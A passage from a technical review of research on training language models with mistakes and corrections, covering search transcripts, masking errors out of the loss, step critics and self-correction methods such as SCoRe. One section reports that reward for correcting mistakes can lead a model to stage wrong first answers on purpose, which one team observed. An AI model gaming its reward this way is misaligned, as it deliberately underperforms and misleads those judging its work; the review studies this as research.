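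### Training on searches

Solving many puzzles involves trying a branch, finding that it fails and returning to an earlier point. The failed branch may have been a sensible choice, unlike a slip such as asking for a line past the end of a file. But the training question is the same, because a model that imitates the search also imitates the failed branches.

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that training on wrong search branches helped. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Simple search programs attempted 500,000 puzzles and recorded every branch they tried. One model with 250 million parameters trained on these records, and another trained on the shortest correct solution to each puzzle. The first model solved 51.27% of new puzzles and the second 25.73%, although only 57% of the first model's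 training records reached a solution.

Gandhi and colleagues also found that the search model made about two arithmetic errors per puzzle. It presumably did not copy these from its training transcripts, since the search programs that generated them do arithmetic correctly. Further training that rewarded correct answers reduced the errors, and the improved models also needed fewer branches to reach a solution.

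Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, found the opposite on the same game, Countdown. They trained one model on records of a depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before trying the next, and another on only the correct path from each successful search. They gave both models the same amount of computation at test time. The first used it for one long search, while the second used it for many separate attempts and passed if any of them was right. The second model did better at every amount of computation they tested. The two papers do not really conflict, because Gandhi and colleagues compared a model that could try many branches with one that wrote out a single solution.

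Qin and colleagues also counted mistakes, which few experiments of this kind do. For the search model, they counted the dead ends it reached before finding the solution, and for the direct model, the attempts it needed. The search model tended to reach more dead ends on the puzzles where the original search program had reached more. The direct model solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts, far fewer than the number of dead ends in the searches. Qin and colleagues write that models trained this way imitate what they see, "including making the mistake before fixing it". The count covers only the puzzles each model solved, and the direct model needs something outside it to recognise a correct answer. Checking an answer is easy in Countdown, but an agent that changes files or sends messages cannot always make ten attempts and keep the best one.

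The results probably differ from those of the maths experiment because the mistakes were of a different kind. Ye and colleagues inserted mistakes at random, and in most visits to a given situation the right step came first. A depth-first search with a fixed rule for ordering branches enters the same wrong branch every time it reaches the same position. The error rate in the data at that position is 100%, and no decoding method will avoid the error. Qin and colleagues improved the search model somewhat by training it on a mixture of 32 search strategies, which fits this account, though the mixture may also have contained better strategies.

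Making the search model larger did not help either. From 3 million to 144 million parameters, the direct model kept improving at Countdown but the search model did not, apparently because it was already close to the success rate of the searches it imitated. When Qin and colleagues shortened the records by leaving out one intermediate step of each search, the search model had to work out that step without writing it down, and it did about as well as the direct model.

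On Sudoku, by contrast, the search model beat the direct model at every size, using puzzles with about 20 of 81 cells filled in. A Sudoku solution takes many more steps than a Countdown one, so a single attempt is much less likely to finish without a mistake. The search program also provided better training examples for Sudoku, since it solved about 98% of those puzzles and only 57% of the Countdown ones.

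A model can also unlearn the mistakes it imitated. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the Countdown search model solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, more than the program it had learned from. Its pattern of dead ends also became less like the program's.

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the best number of wrong branches to include in training before reinforcement learning depended on the puzzle. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on artificial solutions that each entered and backed out of a set number of wrong branches, then applied reinforcement learning. For Countdown, one wrong branch was best for all three models. The smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 38.9% with none, 69.7% with one, 60.8% with two and 32.4% with three. In an easier puzzle about transforming rows of numbers, wrong branches only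 lowered accuracy, which fell for the same model from 90.1% with none to 84.8% with three. For Sudoku, five or ten wrong branches worked best.

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking. Three puzzles are weak evidence for that rule, and the Sudoku results are erratic. The smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 28.9% with five wrong branches but 0% with one and with ten, which suggests that training sometimes failed. The Countdown result is better supported because it also held for a fourth, newer model.

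These results show only whether the final answer was right. The drop in accuracy from 69.7% to 32.4% might therefore mean that the model learned to make needless mistakes, that it made as many mistakes as before but corrected them less well, or that the longer solutions were harder to learn. Most experiments on correction traces have the same limitation. Answering the question directly would require measuring the same model's first-attempt error rate before and after training, with both sampling and greedy decoding, which none of these experiments did.

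### Mistakes made for the sake of correcting them

Supervised fine-tuning can pass on a mistake only by imitation, but reinforcement learning can give the model an incentive to make one. If a model is rewarded for correcting its mistakes, it can increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, describe this danger in a method for teaching models to keep a correct answer when someone disputes it. The model answers a question, writes the strongest case against its answer, judges that case and gives a final answer. They write that, in their own code, they saw a model degrade its first answers, but they give no figures for how often this happens or how large the effect is.

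Abbasloo and Cheng's published reward removes the incentive to stage a mistake. A correct final answer earns 1 point, or 2 if both the first answer and the one proposed against it were wrong. A correct ruling earns 0.4. With only these terms, a model that is right from the start would earn 1.4 points, and a model that recovers from two wrong answers would earn 2.4. The reward also gives 1 point for a correct first answer, which raises the first total to 2.4. Staging a mistake then gains the model nothing even if it recovers, and the trained models found the right answer only about 4% of the time when they started from two wrong ones.

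With this reward, the accuracy of first answers over nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B, about the same as after training for accuracy alone. Abbasloo and Cheng also ran an earlier method, SCoRe, whose second training stage gives 11 points for correcting a wrong first answer and 2 for answering correctly both times. Although this creates a strong incentive to stage mistakes, first answers were still more accurate than before training.

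A reward for the final answer alone gives a model no incentive to stage mistakes, but it does not discourage needless detours either. A model that abandons a correct answer and then finds it again still gets the full reward. Abbasloo and Cheng report that such detours became more common as they trained a model for accuracy only. A developer who later trains another model on the first model's successful runs will pass the detours on to it.

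## How is a mistake kept out of the loss, and what does that gain?

A developer can leave a mistake in the transcript but give it no weight in the loss, so that the model isn't trained to repeat it. Several groups have trained models on the same transcripts with and without such a mask. The models trained with the mask scored higher on average each time, by between a fraction of a point and four points out of 100. Nearly all of these experiments measured how well the models did at their tasks rather than how often they made mistakes. In one experiment that counted the unwanted behaviour directly, masking removed most of it and hardly changed the success rate.

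### The masked loss

Dividing the masked loss by the sum of the weights $m_t$, each of which is 0 or 1, makes it an average over the tokens that still count:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

In the running example, the request for lines 345 to 381 gets a weight of 0, along with any reasoning that led to it. The viewer's error message has a weight of 0 anyway. The remark that the file is shorter than the agent had assumed and the request for lines 345 to 380 both get a weight of 1. The model is therefore never trained to write 381, though it still reads that number while learning to write 380.

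If the loss is averaged over only the unmasked tokens, masking a mistake gives each remaining token more weight. Suppose the bad request has 30 tokens, the remark 20 and the corrected request 30. Masking the bad request raises the weight of each remaining token from 1/80 to 1/50, an increase of 60%. The increase is smaller over a whole dataset. *ROSS* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) retrained a model on answers it had written earlier in its own training, and masked about 10% of the tokens in maths answers and 26% in code answers. Averaging over the rest raises each remaining token's weight by 11% and 36% respectively. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of all target tokens, masked or not, so the remaining tokens keep their original weight.

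The overall scale of the loss matters little, because the usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts its steps to the size of the gradients. But a mask shifts the balance between kinds of data, whichever number the developer divides the loss by. If a training set mixes maths with ordinary conversation and the mask covers only maths text, conversation makes up a larger share of what the model trains on.

### Hiding, deleting and rewriting

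Masking the loss changes what the model trains to write but not what it reads. Other ways of removing a mistake change both.

A developer could hide the bad request from attention, the mechanism a model uses to read earlier tokens. The model would then learn to write that the file is shorter than it had assumed, without seeing any request based on that assumption. Deleting the bad request and the error message but keeping this remark would have the same effect.

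An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that a model trained on recognitions of errors without the errors themselves might learn to announce mistakes it has not made. They gave an agent a written guide to its tasks and collected its successful runs. They then removed the guide from the prompt and fine-tuned the same model on these runs, so that it would behave as if it had the guide. But between 18% and 75% of the runs, depending on the task and the model, contained phrases such as "according to the guide". After training, the models cited guidance they could not see in 12% to 46% of test runs.

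Deleting the whole episode, including the remark, avoids that problem. The request for lines 345 to 380 then directly follows the earlier text, so the model is trained to make that request on its first attempt, which a correction trace never teaches. But deletion also removes the example of recovery, and it is safe only if the mistake had no lasting effects. If the agent had overwritten a file, later tool results would show damage that the shortened transcript doesn't explain.

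Rewriting changes 381 to 380 in the transcript. Like deletion, it trains the model to get the first attempt right but loses the recovery. Someone also has to replace the error message with the lines the viewer would have returned. Masking needs no such repairs and keeps the recovery, but it doesn't directly teach the model what it should have done the first time.

### Finding the flawed steps

The easiest labels to get come from the computer the agent is using. Tao and colleagues searched the terminal's output for error messages with regular expressions, which are text patterns, and masked the agent's response that had caused each message. They exempted errors that arose when the agent reproduced a bug or ran test files, since a script written to reproduce a bug is supposed to fail. The rule would catch the request for line 381 but miss an agent that ignores the message and guesses what the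 rest of the file contains, because a guess produces no error message.

In maths, a known answer can also be used to detect mistakes. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, sampled several solutions to each problem, compared the final answers with the known one, and masked every wrong first solution. They still trained on the critique and revision that a teacher model had written after it. This rule is coarse, because the mask also covers the correct steps that usually come before the first mistake. Detection is unnecessary when a program inserts the mistake. For example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Videos as Trees*, deliberately sent an agent into the wrong part of a long video and masked that move.

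A judge has to find mistakes that leave no such trace. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one intervene while the agent was working. They first trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on half of a collection of expert demonstrations of household chores, online shopping and science experiments, all simulated in text. This model then attempted the tasks from the other half, and a larger model, Qwen1.5-110B, judged each action after seeing its result. When an action was wrong, the larger model explained the error in the first person and supplied a better action, which the simulator carried out. Chen and colleagues kept 708 successful runs that contained corrections. They then went back to the original Llama model and trained it on these runs and the first half of the demonstrations, masking the reasoning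 and action of each flawed step from the loss. The mistakes resemble on-policy errors because they came from a model trained from the same Llama model.

A critic can also review finished runs that a developer would otherwise discard. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 4 Sonnet to label every step of 5,000 failed coding runs as good, unnecessary or harmful, by comparing them with the model's estimate of the shortest correct solution. Only the harmful steps were masked. The labels cost $660, or about 13 cents per run.

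A single step can be hard to judge, because opening a file may be sensible or pointless depending on what the agent does next. *SWE-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups consecutive steps with a common purpose into segments. A language model that can see the reference fix scores each segment from 0 to 10, based on what the segment contributes to the fix, whether a student could learn it from what the agent knew at the time, and whether it contains risky behaviour. Segments that score below a threshold stay in the context but are left out of the loss.

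*ROSS* describes the most elaborate procedure. For maths and code answers that reached the right result, a reviewer model, GLM-5.2, quotes the beginning and end of each passage worth keeping. These passages, read in order, must form a complete and correct solution. A separate call then checks the selected text and sends it back if it still contains an error. If cutting out the error would leave a gap in the reasoning, the procedure drops the whole answer. Review reduced the number of correct maths answers by 22%, from 35,700 to 27,848.

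For agents' transcripts, the reviewer instead marks what to leave out of the loss. It selects the smallest piece of text that contains the whole error and leaves correct text next to it unmasked. A failed command is not necessarily an error, because a reasonable search may find nothing. If the agent forgot a step, there is nothing to mask, and the reviewer must not mask neighbouring text instead.

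For maths and code answers, the reviewer must also exclude from the loss any remark that introduces a correction if it cannot separate that remark from the mistake. This matters for recovery because it removes some of the recognition of mistakes from the loss along with the mistakes themselves.

### What a wrong label costs

Slinko and colleagues checked their critic against their own labels for 444 steps. The critic flagged 28% of the harmful steps, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. For every 100 harmful steps, it would therefore mask 28, leave 72 as targets, and also mask nearly 20 steps that weren't harmful.

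A mistake that goes undetected stays in the loss, so the student is still trained to imitate it. Suppose a teacher errs on 3% of its visits to some step, and a critic masks 28% of those errors at random. The error rate in the student's training targets for that step falls only to about 2.2%, whereas a perfect critic would bring it to zero. In practice, misses are seldom random. For example, a rule that looks for error messages misses every mistake that doesn't produce one, so the rate of those mistakes doesn't fall at all.

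Masking a good step removes an example and can also change how often the student takes that step, because the student learns the frequencies of the examples that remain. Suppose that at some point in a task the teacher looks for a configuration file 40% of the time, and that half of these searches return an error because the file does not exist. If the developer masks the failed searches, 80 of every 100 examples remain, and 20 of them contain a search. The student learns to search 25% of the time instead of 40%, although every search was sensible.

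Something like this may have happened when Slinko and colleagues applied their critic to successful runs as well as failed ones. The trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 32.2% to 29.4%, even though the critic had marked only 4.1% of the steps in the successful runs. The critic counted detours from the shortest path as harmful, so some of those steps were probably useful exploration. Chance may also have contributed, because two models they trained in the same way differed by 1.1 points on average.

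Wrong labels matter less when the mask is small. On one set of puzzles, barely half of the sentences that Liu and colleagues masked for their smaller model were actually flawed, yet the model did not solve fewer puzzles. Across that model's three tasks, the masks covered at most 1.2% of the target tokens and left the agent's actions in the loss. The choice of sentences still mattered, as the success rate on the same puzzles was 10.0% with a simpler detector and 16.75% with the full one.

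### Scores with and without the mask

The table compares models trained on the same transcripts with and without masking. The coding scores are percentages of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues measure a reward between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by 100 here. The scores from *ROSS* are averages over benchmarks in competition maths and programming, and the average for the mixed run also includes a test of following instructions.

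| Experiment | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, 8B model, coding | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Tao and colleagues, 32B model, coding | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| Slinko and colleagues, failed runs only, coding | 28.5 | 29.7 |
| Slinko and colleagues, failed and successful runs, coding | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, five test sets | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| *ROSS*, maths | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| *ROSS*, code | 43.0 | 44.2 |
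| *ROSS*, mixed, six benchmarks | 58.5 | 62.2 |

Masking scored higher in every row, but several of the gains are small. A gain of 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified is ten more issues solved out of 500, and Slinko and colleagues found that two evaluations of the same trained model can differ by as much as 4.8 points. Neither of Tao and colleagues' rows is strong evidence alone. However, they also trained both models without their full recipe's easy-to-hard ordering of tasks, and masking still gained 2.4 and 3.0 points. If masking had no effect, it would score higher in all four comparisons only one time in sixteen.

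Slinko and colleagues evaluated each model seven times. For the failed runs alone, they also repeated the training, three times without the mask and twice with it. The gain from the mask was about one point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.8. On the mixed set, which added 5,000 successful runs, the gain was 3.7 points. The larger gain is odd because the mask did not apply to the successful runs. Variation between trainings may explain part of the difference.

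A developer who already discards failures would compare against a model trained only on successful runs, which scored 30.9%. Adding the failed runs with their harmful steps masked raised the score to 32.2%, or six or seven more issues solved, but took twice as many transcripts. Adding the failed runs without a mask lowered the score from 30.9% to 28.5%. The model trained on successes alone and the one trained with masked failures added both solved 45.8% of issues at least once in seven attempts. The masked failures therefore seem to have made the model more reliable on issues it could already solve sometimes, without widening the range it could solve.

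The same experiment suggests how much masking could help. The untrained student solved 7.0% of the issues. Training it only on failed runs, with nothing masked, raised that to 28.5%, which is nearly the score it reached when trained on successful runs. Most of what this student learned evidently did not depend on whether the teacher's final fix was right.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the effect of masking varied by task, which the average doesn't show. Masking raised the reward for shopping from 0.595 to 0.618, and for science experiments from 0.620 to 0.664 in familiar settings and from 0.576 to 0.660 in unfamiliar ones. It made no difference on unfamiliar household tasks. On familiar household tasks it lowered the reward from 0.816 to 0.716, which is 14 fewer tasks solved out of 140. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these tasks tolerate wrong actions, so a model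 that had learned some wrong actions could explore more widely. The drop is about two standard errors, so it could also be due to chance, especially since there were five test sets in which such a drop could appear.

Their experiment also separates the effect of the correction traces from the effect of the mask. A model trained only on half of the clean demonstrations had an average reward of 0.624. Adding the 708 correction traces without a mask raised it to 0.665, and masking the errors raised it to 0.672. About six sevenths of the improvement therefore came from adding the traces with their errors still in the loss, much as Ye and colleagues found with school maths. The amount of data alone does not explain the improvement, because adding the other half of the clean demonstrations instead, about four times as many transcripts, raised the average only to 0.636.

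Two other papers report gains that are harder to interpret. In one, Han and colleagues found that removing the mask lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's scores on every benchmark. But the mask only limited the damage from fine-tuning, which still reduced the model's average accuracy from 34.1% to 26.5%. The model rose above its starting point only after the reinforcement learning that followed.

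Zheng and colleagues trained models on a tenth of 32,161 successful coding runs, with low-scoring segments masked. These models solved up to 24.2% more issues on SWE-bench Verified, in relative terms, than models trained on all the runs. The two sets of models differed in both transcript selection and masking, so the comparison does not show how much masking contributed.

### Other explanations for the gains

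All of these scores measure solved tasks or progress on them, so a gain could come from better recovery or fewer wasted steps rather than fewer mistakes on first attempts. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agent finished almost the same share of tasks within its limits with the mask (75.4%) as without it (75.3%), so at least there the small gain did not come from running out of steps less often.

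The mask may also remove text that is not a mistake. *ROSS* used a language model to classify what the mask covered in 1,185 transcripts from early and late in training. In maths, the main category was mistakes that were later corrected (72.7% of the early transcripts and 68.3% of the late ones). In code, it was redundant exploration (67.9% and 76.6%), and corrected mistakes made up about a fifth or less.

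Masking improved maths by 0.7 points and code by 1.2. If the benefit came mainly from masking corrected mistakes, maths should have gained more than code. The comparison is rough, because the mask also covered far more of the code answers and the benchmarks differ in difficulty, but it does not support the idea that corrected mistakes are the most harmful part of a successful transcript.

It is also unclear what produced the mixed run's gain of 3.7 points. Instruction following improved the most of the six benchmarks, from 42.5 without the mask to 47.8 with it. But the procedure masks nothing in the instruction-following answers, which are short and contain little reasoning, so this improvement cannot come from leaving out mistakes in them. Masking maths and code text may have given these answers a larger share of the training. Alternatively, training on the flawed maths and code text may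 have damaged instruction following, since its score fell from 44.6 before retraining to 42.5 after retraining without the mask.

Without the mask, the mixed run's average rose only from 58.4 to 58.5. A small change is to be expected when a model trains on its own text, because much of that text only reinforces what it already does. Selecting correct answers should add some signal, but here it added very little until the mask removed part of the text.

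Masking with careful selection can also weaken a model's abilities in other areas. *ROSS* compared its model from the maths-only run with one retrained on every correct answer, without a mask or reviewer. The unmasked model did better on both programming benchmarks and on instruction following, where it scored 36.8 against 34.6. Text that a reviewer considers unnecessary for maths may help preserve other abilities, although the two models also differed in how many answers they trained on.

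*ROSS* measures one bad habit directly. During reinforcement learning, a model with 4 billion parameters had begun to repeat its final answer, and 84.5% of its responses contained at least five marked answers. Retraining with the mask reduced that share to 21.5% and raised maths accuracy from 52.1% to 63.7%. But the comparison is with the model before retraining, and unmasked training on the same selected answers might have achieved much of the same improvement.

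### Counting the unwanted behaviour

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest test of how masking affects behaviour, because they counted how often each trained model cited a guide that was not there. They also tested having a language model rewrite the offending passages. In one household task, the model trained on unaltered runs decided to search a desk "according to the skills", while the models trained on masked or rewritten runs made the same choice without citing a source.

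To find these sentences, they trained a small classifier on labels from a large model. The classifier uses the drop in a sentence's probability when the guide is removed from the context, along with the model's internal representation of the sentence. The drop alone would not be enough, since a good plan also becomes less probable without the guide that suggested it.

The tasks were household chores, online shopping, and puzzles in which the agent must infer a rule for transforming grids of coloured cells. The table gives percentages of test runs for models with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

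| Task and model | Cites absent guide: no mask | Masked | Rewritten | Solves task: no mask | Masked | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 4B | 16.1 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| Shopping, 4B | 46.0 | 3.4 | 13.2 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 37.4 |
| Grid puzzles, 4B | 15.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 16.8 | 9.8 |
| Household, 9B | 33.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 82.8 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| Shopping, 9B | 12.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 46.8 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
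| Grid puzzles, 9B | 37.3 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

Masking reduced the unwanted behaviour by 72% to 95%. The success rate rose by at most 3.5 points, and Liu and colleagues could not distinguish any of the changes in it from chance. If they had measured only success, they would have concluded that the mask did little. The error rate could therefore have fallen substantially in the coding experiments even where the gains were small, but success rates alone are not enough to tell.

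As a control, Liu and colleagues masked randomly chosen sentences that covered about as much text. The smaller shopping model still cited the absent guide in 49.4% of runs, so training on less text does not by itself explain the improvement. Reducing the weight of the flawed sentences also left more of the behaviour in place than masking them completely.

Masking may work less well on ordinary mistakes than these results suggest. Before fine-tuning, the models cited guidance that was not present in at most 1.5% of runs, so the mask only had to prevent a new habit from forming. A student that already asks for lines past the end of a file has to unlearn that habit, and it needs clean examples of the same step to do so. A student can also easily leave a citation out of a sentence, but avoiding a wrong action may require knowledge it lacks. Liu and colleagues trained each version only once, though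 the effect held for both models on all three tasks.

Liu and colleagues found that neither masking nor rewriting was consistently better. Rewriting left less of the behaviour than masking did in the smaller household model, but more in the smaller shopping model. On the grid puzzles, the smaller model solved 16.8% after masking and 9.8% after rewriting. Masking was cheaper. Having a large model check and rewrite 2,281 puzzle runs cost about $1,378, and rewriting only what the classifier had found cost $165. Masking what the classifier had found cost nothing in calls to an outside model, apart from the $464 spent on labels to build the classifier.

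Rewriting was also unusually easy in this case, because the agent's mentions of a guide didn't affect the simulated house or shop. To rewrite a wrong command, a developer would have to run the new command and perhaps everything after it.

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this behaviour during collection by telling the agent not to mention the guide, but the share of household runs with such references rose from 38.9% to 51.9%. Some of the new references were to the instruction itself.

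Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning did not reliably remove the habit either. After 60 further updates that rewarded only success, the models trained without a mask still cited absent guidance at 69% to 86% of their earlier rate, which left their final rates between 8.4% and 35.2%. Models trained on masked or rewritten data ended with rates between 0.4% and 5.2%. Rewarding only success does not directly discourage behaviour that leaves the outcome unchanged, so small slips that an agent always corrects, such as asking for one line too many, could also survive.

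## Do models learn to correct their own mistakes this way?

The main reason to keep mistakes in training transcripts is to teach models to recover from them. Models trained on transcripts that show mistakes being corrected learn to correct mistakes like those in their training data, but they are much worse at correcting the ones they make themselves. In some experiments, they learned to announce a mistake without getting better at fixing it.

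### Errors that a program inserted

The engineers whose self-driving car drifted towards the lane boundary fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the car to steer back. Wu and colleagues tried the equivalent on language models. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, writing out every step. One copy of each model trained only on correct solutions, and the other trained on a mix in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors at random places. Each error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. The loss excluded only the wrong steps.

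Wu and colleagues meant the errors to be realistic. For multiplication, they read through the mistakes made by models trained on clean solutions, then wrote a program to produce similar ones, such as a missing carry or a changed digit. In Sudoku, half of the inserted errors were invalid moves, and the other half were cells filled in before the other numbers had been ruled out.

The extra training raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points for every model. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained roughly 10 points and Gemma gained nothing.

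To test recovery directly, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after their first error and let the trained model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the next step was an admission of a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right. Some of the errors came from the program and others from the copy trained on clean solutions. Wu and colleagues call the copy's errors on-policy. The copy is not the model being tested, but its errors should be close to the ones the tested model would make.

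| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Sibling's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

On multiplication, Qwen flagged 78 of every 100 of its sibling model's errors but corrected only 40. In the other 38 cases, it wrote another wrong step. It repeated the original error in 25% of all failed corrections. The paper's discussion states that a model that recognises an error without correcting it almost always repeats it, but these results don't support that for Qwen on multiplication. A quarter of the 60 failures is 15, so even if all 15 were among the 38 errors that Qwen flagged but didn't correct, it repeated at most 40% of them.

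Sampling at a higher temperature did not close the gap between the two kinds of error. Giving the recognition and the correction more weight in Qwen's multiplication loss did not help either.

Qwen's gain of roughly 10 points on Sudoku is hard to explain by recovery. If Qwen recognises only 8% of first errors, correcting them immediately can fix at most 8 solutions in 100. Some of the improvement probably came from later corrections or from fewer mistakes on first attempts. Wu and colleagues did not count first-attempt errors, so their experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

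### Why covering the real errors did not help

Wu and colleagues checked whether the inserted errors resembled real ones in multiplication. They collected 100 solutions in which the clean copy had made an error, and had their program generate 10,000 wrong versions of the step where each solution went wrong. Depending on the model, between 95.3% and 99.0% of the real errors appeared exactly among these versions. The frequencies were often close too. In 70% of Qwen's cases, the program gave the exact error a probability above 15%.

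This check starts from steps the model gets wrong, whereas the training data had errors at random steps. The difference is large for a model that is usually right. Qwen's clean copy solved 92% of the multiplications. Each takes seven written steps (four products and three additions), so if errors are independent, it gets about 1.2% of steps wrong, and nearly 99 of every 100 inserted errors replaced a step that Qwen would have got right.

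At those steps, an error is easy to spot because it differs from the model's own calculation, and the model can correct it by writing what it would have written anyway. When the model makes a mistake itself, its calculation gives the same wrong result. Training on random errors thus rewards the model for checking steps against its own calculation, which doesn't catch its own mistakes. This explanation goes somewhat beyond what Wu and colleagues tested, but it fits their suggestion that the original wrong step remains the most probable one even after the model has called it a mistake.

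Llama's results on multiplication need a different explanation. A model cannot correct a step it cannot do, and Llama's clean copy solved only 2% of the problems. By the same calculation as before, about 40% of its steps were wrong.

Ye and colleagues found a similar gap with the error detector they added to their clean model. The detector was right 99% of the time overall, but when the model itself had just named a quantity too early, it detected the error only about 60% of the time. The model's mistakes were concentrated in the cases it represented wrongly.

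The self-driving car did not have this problem, because a camera image shows that the car is off-centre regardless of how it got there. Many of an agent's slips are similar. When an agent requests line 381 of a 380-line file, the viewer returns an error message, so the agent can detect the mistake without rechecking its request. The message would be the same whichever model made the request, so a model should learn how to respond about as well from another model's trace as from its own. A false theory about the cause of a bug is more like a wrong sum, since nothing in the text marks it as false. Wu and colleagues' result is a warning mainly about mistakes of that kind.

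### Training on the model's own corrections

If inserted errors are the problem, a developer could instead collect mistakes made by the model being trained. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answered a maths problem, read an instruction saying its solution might contain an error, and answered again. The instruction was the same whether or not the first answer was right.

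They built correction transcripts from the model's own answers in two ways. The first, STaR, kept the transcripts in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and repeated the collection and training three times. The second, Pair-SFT, paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding transcripts in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes. The table gives percentages of 500 test problems. Its last row is for SCoRe, their reinforcement-learning method.

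| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before training, the model changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. Pair-SFT raised the accuracy of second answers by 12.8 points, but almost all of that gain came from leaving right answers alone. The share of problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.4%. Adding the extra transcripts to Pair-SFT produced a model whose second answer was never better or worse than its first. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". A model can do well on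 the training problems by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, without learning to revise.

First answers did not get noticeably worse, even though every transcript in the plain STaR and Pair-SFT sets began with a wrong answer. With 500 problems, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

Kumar and colleagues identify a second problem, distribution shift, in which the mistakes in the training data stop matching the mistakes the model makes. During Pair-SFT, they tracked how well the model corrected two sets of first answers: a fixed set from the original model and a new set written by the model in training. The model got better at correcting the fixed answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Because training changes the weights, a mistake that was on-policy when the developer collected it may no longer be on-policy later in training.

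The same contrast appeared in programming. Pair-SFT raised the share of PaLM 2's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%. But it made Gemini worse at revising its own programs. Before training, Gemini's second attempts were 3.0 percentage points more accurate than its first attempts, and after training they were 1.8 points less accurate. Testing only on PaLM 2's programs would have suggested that the training worked.

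### Reinforcement learning on fresh mistakes

Like DAgger, reinforcement learning avoids stale data because the model keeps writing new first answers as it trains. But training on fresh mistakes is not enough to prevent the collapse. Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, so the model got the same reward for repeating a right answer as for correcting a wrong one. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not widen.

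SCoRe therefore works in two stages. The first rewards the second answer and penalises any change in how the model writes its first answers, so the model can gain only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. Correcting a wrong answer earns $\alpha$ extra points and spoiling a right one costs $\alpha$. This bonus is also what creates the incentive to stage mistakes that worried Abbasloo and Cheng. Both stages contributed. Second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than first ones with the full method, 2.2 points without the first stage, and 2.6 points without the bonus.

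SCoRe raised the accuracy of second answers on maths problems from 41.4% to 64.4%. As the table shows, 14.4 of those 23 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, 7.4 from better first answers, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. Because there were fewer wrong first answers to correct, the share corrected rose more than that last figure suggests, from about one in ten to one in seven. On maths, SCoRe mostly taught the model when not to change an answer. It taught more correction in programming, where the share of problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

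These models are from 2024. Later reasoning models often correct themselves within a single answer without being told to. Developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, or on transcripts from models trained that way. Wu and colleagues suggest that their negative result helps explain why on-policy reinforcement learning works so well, though they did not run it on their tasks.

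### Building a skill and triggering one

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Ye and colleagues found that LoRA was not enough to teach correction. They took models pretrained on clean maths solutions, which averaged 91.8% accuracy, and fine-tuned them on solutions with corrected mistakes at a rate of 0.2. The best LoRA run reached only 92.9%, and the worst fell to 85.2%. When they instead trained all the weights, on as many tokens as in the original pretraining, accuracy rose to 96.9%.

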